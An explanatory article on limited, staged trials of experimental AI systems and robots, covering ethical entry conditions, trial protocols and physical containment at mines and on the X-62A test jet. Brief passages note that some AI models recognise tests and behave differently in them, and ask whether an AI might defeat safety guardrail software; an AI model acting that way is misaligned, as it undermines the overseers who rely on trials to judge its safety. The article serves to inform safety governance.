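# Limited trials of experimental AI systems and robots at isolated sites

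## What a limited trial is, and why it is held

A limited trial is a period in which a new AI system or robot does real work under deliberate limits on where it operates, what it may do, who uses it or how much work it does, partly so that its developer can learn about its risks. Developers hold such trials for physical machines, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and drones, and for software, such as programs that read medical scans or agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help). A limited trial falls between a laboratory test and general release. In a laboratory test, a car might drive down a simulated street or an agent might book flights on a dummy website, so a mistake has no serious consequences. A limited trial involves real roads or patients, so a mistake can do damage, but the developer chooses which roads or patients are involved. After general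 release, any customer or member of the public can use the system, and the developer no longer chooses who uses it or where.

A trial is limited partly by its isolated site, a bounded setting that keeps the system's effects from spreading. The site may be a physical place, such as a fenced warehouse yard where a delivery robot drives among trained staff. It may be a computing environment, such as a server without an internet connection on which an agent repairs a company's code. It may also be a closed group of users, such as the doctors on one hospital ward, if only they can open a new diagnostic program. The closed group is the least isolated of the three because the ward's patients go home, and harm stays small only because few people use the program.

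The operating scope sets the trial's other limits: what the system may do, how often, where, on whom and under what human review. The diagnostic program might start with one type of scan and twenty patients a day, with a radiologist also reading every scan. A stage is a period of operation at one fixed scope. A new stage begins when the hospital allows fifty patients a day or lets the radiologist skip the easy scans.

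### Known and unknown risks

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks on that basis. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and display, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in some respects and not others. Nuclear power had been in operation for more than fifty years by 2015, but almost none of that experience was relevant to storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

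Experience can reveal unknown risks, which foresight often cannot. A known risk is a kind of harm that somebody has already identified, even if its probability is uncertain. For example, the risk that a delivery robot will hit a pedestrian is known before the first robot leaves the factory, whether it happens once in a thousand trips or once in ten million. An unknown risk is a kind of harm that nobody has identified in advance. Before operation starts, a careful team can hope to list all the known risks, but it cannot list any of the unknown ones. According to Van de Poel, medical researchers usually know at least which effects are possible, while researchers working with new technology sometimes do not.

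Engineers have methods for adding to the list before anything runs. One is to take each part of a system and ask how it could fail. Another is to go through a process with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" and ask what each deviation would cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well such methods suit frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Engineers developed these methods for bounded systems that behave predictably, and the methods capture unknown risks poorly. Databases of past AI incidents are of limited help because they rely on voluntary reports, favour events that drew publicity, and can't include events that haven't happened yet. Developers also often assess a model early, whereas many harms emerge only after other firms have built it into products and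 large numbers of people use them.

Trying harder to foresee everything also has a drawback. Van de Poel gives the example of "grey goo", a thrilling but very unlikely scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. It drew attention away from the more ordinary ethical problems of nanotechnology.

### Why exposure starts small

The basic argument for a limited trial rests on two claims. The first is that harm grows with exposure. Suppose a fault injures one person in every thousand uses. A trial that halts at the first injury will, on average, have run for a thousand uses and hurt one person. A general release that reaches a million uses before anyone traces the injuries to their cause will have hurt about a thousand. The second claim is that some knowledge comes only from exposure. *Trust in Science*, an essay on the ban on editing inherited human genes,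 quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in a 1975 conference on the hazards of genetic engineering. He asked how anyone could determine the reality "without experimenting…without taking a minimum of risk". If both claims hold, anyone who wants the technology must accept some exposure, and learning does the least harm while that exposure is small.

Another reason for early trials is the control dilemma, described by the technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know its effects. By the time they know them, the technology is often so entrenched that it is hard to change. In response, van de Poel proposes introducing technology gradually, with monitoring and correction at each step, and sets sixteen conditions for such an experiment on society to be acceptable. The idea of gradual change is older than AI. The philosopher Karl Popper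 argued for social reform in small steps that let people learn from their mistakes, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom held that planners with limited information do best to "muddle through" in short steps.

But this argument assumes that the harm appears before the next exposure. Two drug trials show how this assumption can fail. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes a 2006 London trial in which researchers gave six healthy volunteers an antibody of that name, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered multiple organ failure. The trial was very small, but the researchers didn't leave enough time between volunteers, and the first was already ill when the sixth received the infusion. The reactions began within minutes, so waiting even a day after the first volunteer would probably have spared most of the others. The European Medicines Agency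 responded in 2007 with a guideline on first trials in humans, and revised it after a volunteer died in a 2016 trial in Rennes, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

Waiting a day would not have revealed the harm from fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B that Attarwala also discusses. A pilot study treated 43 patients for two or four weeks, and initial examinations found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next study, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients then fell severely ill. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. Keeping the pilot small did not protect anyone from harm that took longer to appear than the pilot lasted, and stopping the drug did not reverse the effects of doses already taken.

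### The usual sequence

Developers seldom go straight from the laboratory to a limited trial. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual sequence in four steps. The paper is for organisations that run several agents together, each powered by a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots), but the order suits most systems. A shop that wants agents to handle refunds, for example, could follow it.

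It begins with simulation, in which the agents deal with invented customers in simplified situations. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the shop has to repeat each simulation many times, and even then a rare failure may never appear. The failure rate will also be different in real life. Reid and colleagues suggest planning for a rate of *p* × *n*, where *p* is the simulated failure rate and *n* is a safety factor. If 1% of simulated refunds go wrong and the shop picks a factor of five, it should prepare for 5%. The factor should be larger the less the simulation resembles the real setting, but choosing it is a matter of judgement.

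The shop next runs a closed test, in which the agents work under realistic constraints, perhaps on a copy of the real customer database, but in full isolation, so no money moves. It then holds a limited trial. The agents pay real refunds, but only a few dozen a day, and a supervisor (a person with authority to correct or stop the system) approves each payment. The trial may run through several stages as the shop raises the daily number or lets small refunds go through without approval. Finally, the shop puts the agents into wider use and monitors them for known failures, while keeping a way for unknown ones to surface, such as customer complaints.

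Each step checks the conclusions of the one before. If the agents do worse in the closed test than in simulation, the shop should find out why before it lets them handle money. Reid and colleagues point out that heavy supervision in a limited trial can hide problems that emerge only when people step back. If the supervisor quietly corrects every odd payment, the trial shows that the agents and supervisor work well together but gives little evidence of how the agents would perform alone.

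### Precedents in medicine and biotechnology

Drug regulators run the best-known version of this sequence. *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US drug regulator, the FDA, says a new drug goes first to 20 to 100 people for several months, then to up to several hundred patients for up to two years, then to between 300 and 3,000 for one to four years. Longer and larger studies are more likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so only six or seven in a hundred get through all three. The regulator can also delay or stop a trial that exposes people to unreasonable risk. AI trials also grow from phase to phase, and in the best of them a product can be rejected between phases. But developers routinely alter software during a trial, whereas a drug's compound stays the same from the first phase to the third.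 Reid and colleagues warn that rewording an instruction or adding one tool in effect creates a different agent, to which the earlier results may no longer apply.

Molecular biologists contributed the idea of matching isolation to hazard. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and in 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommends that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible, with strict standards at the start and revisions as knowledge grows. It defines four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste.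 The researchers also relied on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and called for rigorous tests of that weakness before anyone trusted it. They postponed some experiments altogether, including work with highly dangerous pathogens and toxin genes, because no available containment was good enough. Keeping a trial small is not enough protection when a single escape would do too much harm. Developers who give a more capable AI system a more tightly closed computing environment follow the same reasoning, but some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem the biologists did not face with bacteria.

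Plant breeders extended this sequence to outdoor trials. In July 1986 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommended that modified organisms be tested first in the laboratory, then in the greenhouse, then in limited field tests and finally in large ones. *Basic framework for risk assessment for transgenic plants developed by the OECD* (Bergmans, 2006) credits a book the OECD published that year with coining the term "step-by-step". The European Union later included the principle in the preamble to *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), under which developers may loosen containment and enlarge a release only if evaluation of the earlier steps supports the next one. Anyone who widens an AI trial based on evidence from the previous stage applies much the same rule.

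However, crops can escape from trial fields. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), an audit report for the US Congress, lists six known cases since 2000 in which regulated modified crops entered food or animal feed without authorisation. In one, described in FoodNavigator's *Greater vigilance needed for GE crops* (2008), traces of modified rice were found in ordinary supplies in August 2006, and several countries refused American rice. APHIS's *Noncompliance History*, the US plant-health agency's list of breaches, includes suspected modified wheat found growing at a Montana research centre in July 2014, eleven years after the last field trial there. An investigation confirmed that the wheat was modified.

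Crops and drugs spread slowly because a company must grow seed for every new field and manufacture every new dose, which leaves time to notice mistakes. But a software developer can go from a hundred users to a million by changing a setting. The nearest biological parallel is the mosquito that scientists modify to fight malaria. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) advises testing these insects in four phases: in the laboratory, in a large outdoor cage or a geographically isolated place, in a series of open releases, and in public health use with continued monitoring. It also advises researchers to set "go" and "no-go" criteria for moving to the next phase. This works well for sterile males, whose modification dies out when releases stop, but badly for mosquitoes with a gene drive, a mechanism that passes a modification to more offspring than normal inheritance would. *Pathway to Deployment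 of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) notes that some drives are designed to keep spreading after releases end, and that removing them would be difficult if harm appeared. For the types intended to spread furthest, WHO accepts that separate phases may be impossible once the insects leave the laboratory, so it puts more weight on safety tests and risk assessment before then.

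AI systems also differ in how far a release can be reversed. A program that runs only on its developer's own servers is like the sterile male because the developer can switch it off, though not undo what it has already done. A model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download is closer to the gene drive, since nobody can recall the copies. Some developers have released language models in stages for this reason, but after the last stage they can no longer control who has the model, so they have to learn what they need to know before then.

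## The conditions for starting a trial

Starting small limits the damage a new system can do, but a developer must still meet certain conditions, called entry criteria, before exposing anyone to it in a trial. Van de Poel's sixteen conditions for experiments on society can serve as a general set. He derived them from four principles of medical ethics: non-maleficence (avoid doing harm), beneficence (do good), respect for autonomy (let people make their own choices) and justice (share burdens and benefits fairly).

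To find out what the principles demand in practice, he went through three codes for experiments on people: the Nuremberg Code, a response to the Nazi experiments of the Second World War; the Helsinki Declaration on medical research; and the Common Rule, the main US regulation for federally funded research. He labelled each article with the principle behind it, grouped articles with similar demands, and rewrote the demands to apply to technology. Some needed little change. Others did not carry over, because medical researchers usually know who their subjects are, and each subject usually runs a separate risk, whereas an explosion at a chemical plant, for example, harms everyone nearby at once.

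| Principle | Conditions (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring of data and risks, with care for privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. Flexible set-up, without lock-in to the technology<br>7. No damage to resilience |
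| Beneficence | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Information for the people exposed<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Influence for those people over the experiment<br>13. Freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

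### Avoiding harm

A developer must exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about a technology before people meet it in daily life. Makers of driverless cars can fairly argue that those ways are not enough. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, mention a Google car that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included. A similar argument applies to language models. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, a dissertation on testing technology in real settings, points out that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) may cover only the abilities people already know about, and can't measure effects on society such as lost jobs. These arguments show that laboratory work is not enough, but a particular developer may still not have done enough of it. To meet the condition, a developer should be able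 to name something that only live operation can reveal, such as whether nurses start to ignore a robot's alarms on a busy ward.

Once the trial is running, the developer must watch for harm and be able and willing to adapt the system or stop it. A hospital that pays for access to another company's language model can stop using it at any time but, as Mollen notes, can't alter the model when something goes wrong. A start-up with investors waiting may be able to stop its system but reluctant to do so. Van de Poel ties monitoring to privacy, since a camera that records near misses also records everyone who walks past.

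Van de Poel is more lenient about containing risk than the medical codes are. The Nuremberg Code has a rule against experiments likely to cause death or disabling injury. He has no equivalent, because nobody can rule out particular harms from a technology whose effects are partly unknown. A company that tests cars on public roads, for example, cannot promise that nobody will die. The word "reasonably" also leaves plenty of room for argument about how much the company should spend to prevent a death.

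Scaling up in steps limits harm and helps the developer learn. If a hospital adds a new type of scan one month and a new group of patients the next, it is more likely to trace a fault to its cause than if it changes both at once.

The conditions on lock-in and resilience concern how the trial affects everything around it. Suppose a hospital dismisses its night-time radiologists on the day an AI trial begins. Even if it has contained every risk it identified, it can no longer easily go back, and it has nobody to step in if the program fails unexpectedly.

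### Benefit and responsibility

Van de Poel requires a reason to expect some social benefit from a trial, even one that seems harmless. He argues that an experimental technology always carries some possibility of unknown harm, and that it is wrong to impose even that possibility without a reason to expect some good from it. Unlike the medical codes, he doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because people know too little about an experimental technology to weigh the two. This test is easier to apply but also easier to pass, since most developers can describe some benefit that they reasonably expect.

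Responsibilities need to be stated explicitly because a technology trial often has no equivalent of the doctor in charge of a medical trial. In a trial of delivery robots, one company may build the robots and another operate them, while the city controls the pavements and a shop decides what they carry. If a robot starts blocking wheelchair ramps, each can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. They may also learn little from the trial unless they have agreed beforehand who collects complaints and who can halt the robots.

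### Consent and its substitutes

Medical researchers usually protect people's autonomy through informed consent, which means explaining the study and letting each person freely agree or refuse. In a 1983 engineering ethics textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same rule for new technology. Van de Poel sees three problems with it. Organisers often can't identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if they could, any one of those people could veto the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else. And when the risks are unknown, nobody has the information a rational person would want before agreeing.

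Martin and Schinzinger suggested that when people are hard to find, organisers could publish the information widely and let a group with similar interests and exposure consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If so, one person can again veto the trial. If a majority is enough, the arrangement may be fair, but it is doubtful that it still counts as informed consent. He therefore breaks consent into four conditions: people receive information, a democratically legitimate body approves the trial, the people exposed can influence it, and they can withdraw. Since a majority might still vote to sacrifice a few people for the common good, he relies on influence, withdrawal and the three conditions of justice to protect those few.

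In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a four-lane road near Tempe, Arizona. According to Mollen, Uber operated there with little regulatory oversight, and neither the company nor the state had told the public about the test. Any official approval therefore meant little as collective consent, because the people it was supposed to represent did not know the test was happening. Both the lack of information and the lack of consent were avoidable. Mollen cites McDermott and Hatemi, two political scientists who argue that researchers able to reach millions of people with an experiment can also warn them by radio, billboard or phone alert. The city could also have given residents some influence, for instance through a local panel with a say over routes and hours.

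Withdrawal is harder, because although a passenger can get out of the car, a pedestrian can avoid it only by staying off the roads where it drives. Mollen calls this coupling, meaning that an organiser ties together two choices that used to be separate, so nobody can walk down the street without taking part in the experiment. How serious this is depends on what people would have to give up to avoid the experiment, how risky it is, and how much control they have over the arrangement. Shoppers who dislike a supermarket's trial of shoplifting-detection software can usually go elsewhere. Someone who lives on a test route can't, and faces a much greater risk from a two-tonne car.

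Van de Poel gives up individual consent partly because organisers can't identify everyone affected, yet he still requires that people be able to withdraw, that vulnerable people be protected and that harm be compensated. Mollen argues that these conditions are also difficult to meet without knowing who the people are. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara around 1960 and offered compensation to those affected only in 2010. By then, many of them had died or were difficult to identify.

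An isolated site makes this problem much smaller. When Amazon tested a robot called Digit in its own warehouses, it could in principle have listed and asked everyone who would meet it. The Dutch police could not do this when they tested aggression-detecting sensors on a nightlife street in Eindhoven. But even people who are asked may not be free to refuse. A warehouse worker may be afraid to say no, and residents of the experimental houses on the Delft University of Technology campus can leave the research only by moving house. Mollen considers having to move a penalty for withdrawing, and suggests that such houses should take only temporary visitors who have another home.

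Emergency medicine offers a model for trials where people can't be asked for consent in advance. US rules let an ethics board approve some emergency research on unconscious patients without their consent, provided that the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues argue that approval by public authorities can serve much the same purpose for driverless cars, if companies give those authorities enough data to make an informed decision. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because an unconscious patient may be saved by the experimental treatment, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from meeting a test car. It's also not obvious who the community is, since a city council answers to its residents but not to the commuters and lorry drivers who use the same roads.

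When the risk is very low, organisers can reasonably seek less consent. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a study that put two robotic rubbish bins in New York plazas. The researchers asked people who had engaged with a bin for recorded verbal consent afterwards, and sought none from passers-by. They argued that the study posed minimal risk, although they acknowledged that using hidden operators could count as deception. Their reasoning doesn't extend to cars, because asking permission afterwards can't undo a collision. Van de Poel's substitutes can make a trial near bystanders more legitimate, but they don't give a pedestrian the choice that a patient has, so the organisers of a risky trial have to rely more on containment and compensation.

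### The trial protocol

Since the conditions are general, a developer needs to turn them into a written protocol before the trial begins. For the diagnostic program that starts with one type of scan and twenty patients a day, the protocol should open with a question, such as whether the program identifies urgent chest X-rays sooner than the present queue does, without delaying other urgent cases. A hospital that can't write down such a question probably has no need to expose patients to the program. The protocol then sets the operating scope, down to the machines that supply the scans, and anything outside that scope requires a new decision.

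The trial also needs named supervisors assigned to each shift, all with the authority to switch the program off without first asking a manager. They need stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for pausing or ending the trial. For example, a rule might stop the program if it marks a collapsed lung as non-urgent, or if the supervisor on duty is called away. It is much easier to agree on these rules before the trial has produced a success that someone wants to protect.

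The section on incident reporting should define an incident, name the person who receives reports and set a deadline for sending them. It should cover near misses as well as injuries, let patients and junior staff report directly, and accept complaints that fit no category on the form. Goedicke and colleagues point to the FDA's system for medical devices, in which manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to a public database. Competitors can then learn from a failure without repeating it. The protocol also needs exit criteria, the conditions that must hold before the hospital widens the trial's scope, and these should require some evidence on harm, not just on speed or popularity with staff.

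A protocol with only these parts would barely address autonomy or justice. It also needs a page on what patients will be told about the trial, how they can opt out and who pays if the program harms them.

### One hospital's framework

The framework of one NHS trust, a public hospital organisation in England, shows how much of this a hospital may do. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Setting up an ‘implementation and governance framework’ for Artificial Intelligence (AI) pilot studies* describes how a consultant radiologist at the trust wanted AI to help sort breast and chest scans. Britain was short of radiologists and the trust had a large backlog of chest X-rays, so AI could plausibly help. Before starting any project, the trust set up a working group, which at first met every two to three months, and a project management group, which met monthly. Members included a clinical safety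 officer, the head of information governance and the clinical lead for AI. Each study had a detailed project plan with a section on risk, ethical approval where appropriate, and a formal close-down at the end.

The order of work also fits the conditions well. Staff first mapped a scan's whole path through the hospital. They then tested the program on past scans to check that it suited the trust's patients and equipment. After that, radiologists tried it alongside their normal work in what the trust called silent mode. This is a form of shadow running, in which a system works on live inputs while people record its outputs but do not act on them. When the program missed something that a human had caught, the radiologist asked the company for an explanation and changes. The trust also asked suppliers to share their training data to make sure that the program would suit the area's diverse population,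 which is a practical step towards distributing risk fairly.

The case study does not cover how patients would learn about a pilot, whether they could opt out, what result would stop it, or who would compensate a patient for harm. The project plans may have covered some of this. The gaps matter little in silent mode, when the program does not influence care, although patients might still object to the use of their data. They would matter as soon as the program began setting the order in which radiologists read X-rays, because it could put a patient with cancer at the back of a long queue. A committee that meets once a month would be too slow to catch this, so somebody on the ward would need the authority to stop the program the same day.

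### Objections

Van de Poel's sixteen conditions have no weights or thresholds, so they don't settle whether a trial that meets only fourteen may start. He says that he did not intend a checklist. Each condition is a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and experience may show that the list needs revising. He also distrusts any formula that would settle every case without public debate. That is a sensible position for a philosopher, but it leaves a company free to pick and choose among the conditions when it judges its own product. The company can reduce this problem by stating in its protocol which conditions the trial doesn't meet and why, and leaving the decision to somebody outside the company. Mollen adds that organisers need a reason for every norm they set aside, and that these reasons must be compatible. For example, a company that excuses the lack of consent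 because the risk is trivial can't also justify filming the whole street because the risk is grave.

A second complaint is that trials are unfair, because people near a test car bear the risk while the company gains most of the knowledge. Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies compensate the public by sharing data through a trusted body, with extra detail on crashes, near-crashes and disengagements (moments when the automated driving cuts out or the human driver takes over). This would spare the public some duplicate tests and could make all the cars safer sooner. However, it would help cities that hosted no tests as much as those that did. To compensate the host neighbourhood specifically, a company would have to offer something local, such as early access to the service or a fund that pays injured bystanders without a long lawsuit. Mollen also warns that developers may be drawn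 to places with weak oversight or to people who know little about the risks, and a payment to residents wouldn't make that choice of site fair.

The complaint is more serious when the trial studies the residents themselves. *Exploitation as innovation* (Taylor, 2021) argues that some urban living labs (neighbourhoods where organisations try out technology on daily life) use technology to test the residents rather than testing the technology itself. These labs aim to learn how to influence people outside them, so Taylor wants research ethics rules to apply to them. Van de Poel's framework also gives grounds for refusing such a trial, because better techniques for manipulating people offer little social benefit.

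Critics also suspect that some trials are really advertisements. In *Testing future societies*, Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer (2019) studied two German energy projects, one on an urban campus and one in a rural network, through five years of fieldwork and about three dozen interviews. They found a tension between open-ended experiment and pressure to demonstrate success. An organiser who has promised investors or a minister a showcase has little reason to look for faults. Engels and colleagues recommend rethinking what counts as success and planning for reversal from the start. A developer can act on this by counting a trial as successful if it leads them to abandon a bad product, and by publishing the question and stopping rules before the trial and the results afterwards, whatever they are.

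Others worry that calling a project a "trial" can be a way to avoid regulation. When Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront, the city committed to waiving many existing rules on building, transport and energy. In 2018 a member of the project's advisory board resigned, complaining that its leaders kept dodging questions from residents and the press. Engels and colleagues would rather use such places to develop new rules alongside the technology than treat them as zones with fewer rules.

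Partnerships between companies and universities offer a less obvious way to avoid ethics review. Mollen describes how Facebook altered the mix of positive and negative posts that users saw, to find out whether moods spread online, and shared the data with researchers at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of trying to avoid review, but others could use the same method deliberately. Companies might argue that their work is less risky than university research or has different aims. Mollen rejects both arguments because each kind of research includes risky and harmless studies, and each can serve commercial or public ends. However, Mollen concedes that whether company researchers have different professional duties is an open question. Mollen proposes that all the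 partners in a trial follow the same ethical rules. Those rules could not simply be copied from medicine, because medical rules assume that researchers know who their subjects are, and Mollen leaves the writing of a new code to future work.

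## Physical isolation of robots and vehicles

Van de Poel asks developers to contain a trial's risks as far as reasonably possible. They can run a robot or vehicle far from the public, put a barrier around it, or keep a person ready to take over. Most sites combine these measures because each can fail.

### How a site limits harm

Distance protects people from a runaway machine if the machine stops before it reaches them. Fukushima Robot Test Field (2026), a Japanese centre for testing drones and other robots, has a runway 20 metres wide inside a buffer zone 200 metres wide. If the runway lies down the middle, that leaves 90 metres on each side. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses all power at a height of 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds to fall. If it was flying sideways at 20 metres a second, it would land at the edge of the zone. A drone that stops responding to commands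 but keeps its motors running could go much further. The centre also has an airfield surrounded by a net that could catch such a drone.

A fence keeps people out of a machine's reach, but workers need a gate to get in. Engineers fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. The interlock doesn't protect workers if a technician tapes the switch down to save time, or if someone shuts the gate and restarts the machine while a colleague is still inside.

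Limits on speed and force reduce the damage if a machine hits someone. A moving machine's energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy. A slow truck can still crush a person, and a weak robot arm can injure someone badly if it is holding a blade.

A geofence is a boundary in software. The vehicle compares its position with a map and turns or stops before it crosses the boundary. This helps in open country or in the air, where a physical fence is impractical, but it fails if the position reading is wrong, the map is out of date or the vehicle can't turn or stop in time.

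An independent stop control, such as a button wired directly to the brakes, can stop the machine if the software that normally does so fails. Somebody still has to notice the danger and reach the button. Stopping must also be safe, which it usually is for a delivery robot on a pavement but not for an aircraft. An aircraft needs a fallback that does not rely on the system under test, such as a simpler controller that returns it to level flight. Such a fallback protects only against dangers its designers thought to monitor.

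### Driverless trucks at remote mines

Iron-ore mines in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region of Western Australia, are isolated mainly by their location. The mining company Rio Tinto began a trial of driverless haul trucks there in 2008. By 2018 the trucks had moved more than a billion tonnes of ore and waste, according to Rio Tinto (2018), and in 2017 they carried about a quarter of the material at its Pilbara mines. Driverless haulage is now routine, and the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* cites an estimate of more than 2,000 such trucks worldwide, about four times as many as four years earlier.

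Distance keeps the public away from a remote mine, but miners still drive water carts, graders and pick-ups among the driverless trucks. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, therefore recommends separating driverless from crewed vehicles where possible, controlling every entrance to the driverless area, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. It says engineers should set up and test new equipment in a suitable area, such as an isolated one. If part of the system fails, it should shut down to a safe condition. The code also says the mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one, even when the trucks lose communications.

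Two incidents show how these measures can fail. In the first, described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller on a night shift told a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground. No fence separated the truck from a water cart coming the other way. The water cart's driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of that path, and the truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries.

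*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator, DMIRS, describes the second incident. A communications trailer failed, and several vehicles lost contact with the network. The control system put a virtual safety zone around them, and two driverless trucks stopped because of it, as designed. Staff wrongly believed that these trucks had also lost contact and could not move, so they sent two operators to board them while others deactivated the vehicles that really were out of contact. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the safety zone disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove on. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

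The trucks had lights showing their mode, but the operators didn't look at them. DMIRS also lists a poor understanding of how the trucks behave in each mode, and earlier communication faults that may have made staff less wary. A stopped machine is not necessarily safe to approach, so a trial needs a way to lock the machine in the stopped state and a signal that people on the ground will check.

Driverless trucks may still be safer than crewed ones. AMSJ, an Australian safety magazine, reported that the mining company BHP told investors its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. But this is the company's own comparison, and the mines may also differ in layout and traffic. Keeping people away also doesn't remove the hazards of the ground. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributes a collision between two driverless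 trucks there to road conditions, apparently not to a fault in the control system.

### An AI pilot with people aboard

The US Air Force relies more on people and independent equipment to contain its experiments with AI pilots. Its X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses to test new ways of controlling an aircraft. AI agents controlled it on 12 flights in December 2022, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Their opponents were simulated, so the AI could make a bad move without hitting a real aircraft.

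The Air Force made the tests harder in steps. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, first defending, then attacking, and finally approaching nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), published by the base, reports 21 test flights in total and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights. The magazine article adds that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The programmers added such a rule before the AI flew a real jet.

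The aircraft's main protection was much older than the AI. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers replaced much of the jet's hardware and software in 2022 but left this system alone, so they could keep rewriting the AI without trusting each new version. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that no test had posed more risk than ordinary F-16 flying.

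The handover depends on a pilot who is paying attention and doesn't panic. Gray said that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", so a pilot has to wait a moment while the aircraft recovers. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic system cut in.

The test range is another layer of isolation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety study for a proposed flight with an AI-controlled wingman, specifies that a human pilot should fly the aircraft into the range before the test and out of it afterwards. The team would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand. If anything happened outside the foreseeable conditions, the pilots of both aircraft would take over and end the test. This limits the harm from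 unknown risks, but it also ends the test just when something new has happened.

Engineers have also tested a geofence on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software called Guardrails that gradually takes over as the aircraft nears a limit. Several times a second, a program of this kind can ask what would happen if the aircraft began a safe manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The closest the aircraft would then come to breaking a limit is its safety margin, *h*. The software blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

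command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command

The weight λ equals e^(−β*h*) while the margin is positive and 1 once it is gone. The engineers choose β. The pilot's command keeps about 95% of its weight when β*h* is 3, but only about 10% when β*h* falls to 0.1. The pilot can thus fly freely in the middle of the permitted area but can't fly past its edge.

In September 2024 human pilots flew 14 tests of the software, some of them deliberately trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above a floor at 18,700 feet, below a ceiling at 22,700 feet and within a vertical boundary in the air. The software enforced a 4 g limit on acceleration by capping the command, and the aircraft exceeded that limit by fractions of a g because its real controls were more complicated than the model. The jet also bounced gently up and down when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The model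 ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. A developer can allow for such errors by drawing the software boundary well inside the real one. Because the tests used human pilots, they don't show whether an AI would find a way to defeat the software that a person would not.

In April 2026 an AI agent used the X-62A's infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. In a parallel project the school fitted an outside company's agent and tested updated rules for keeping it within the operator's limits. More realistic opponents place greater demands on the safety pilots and the independent fallback.

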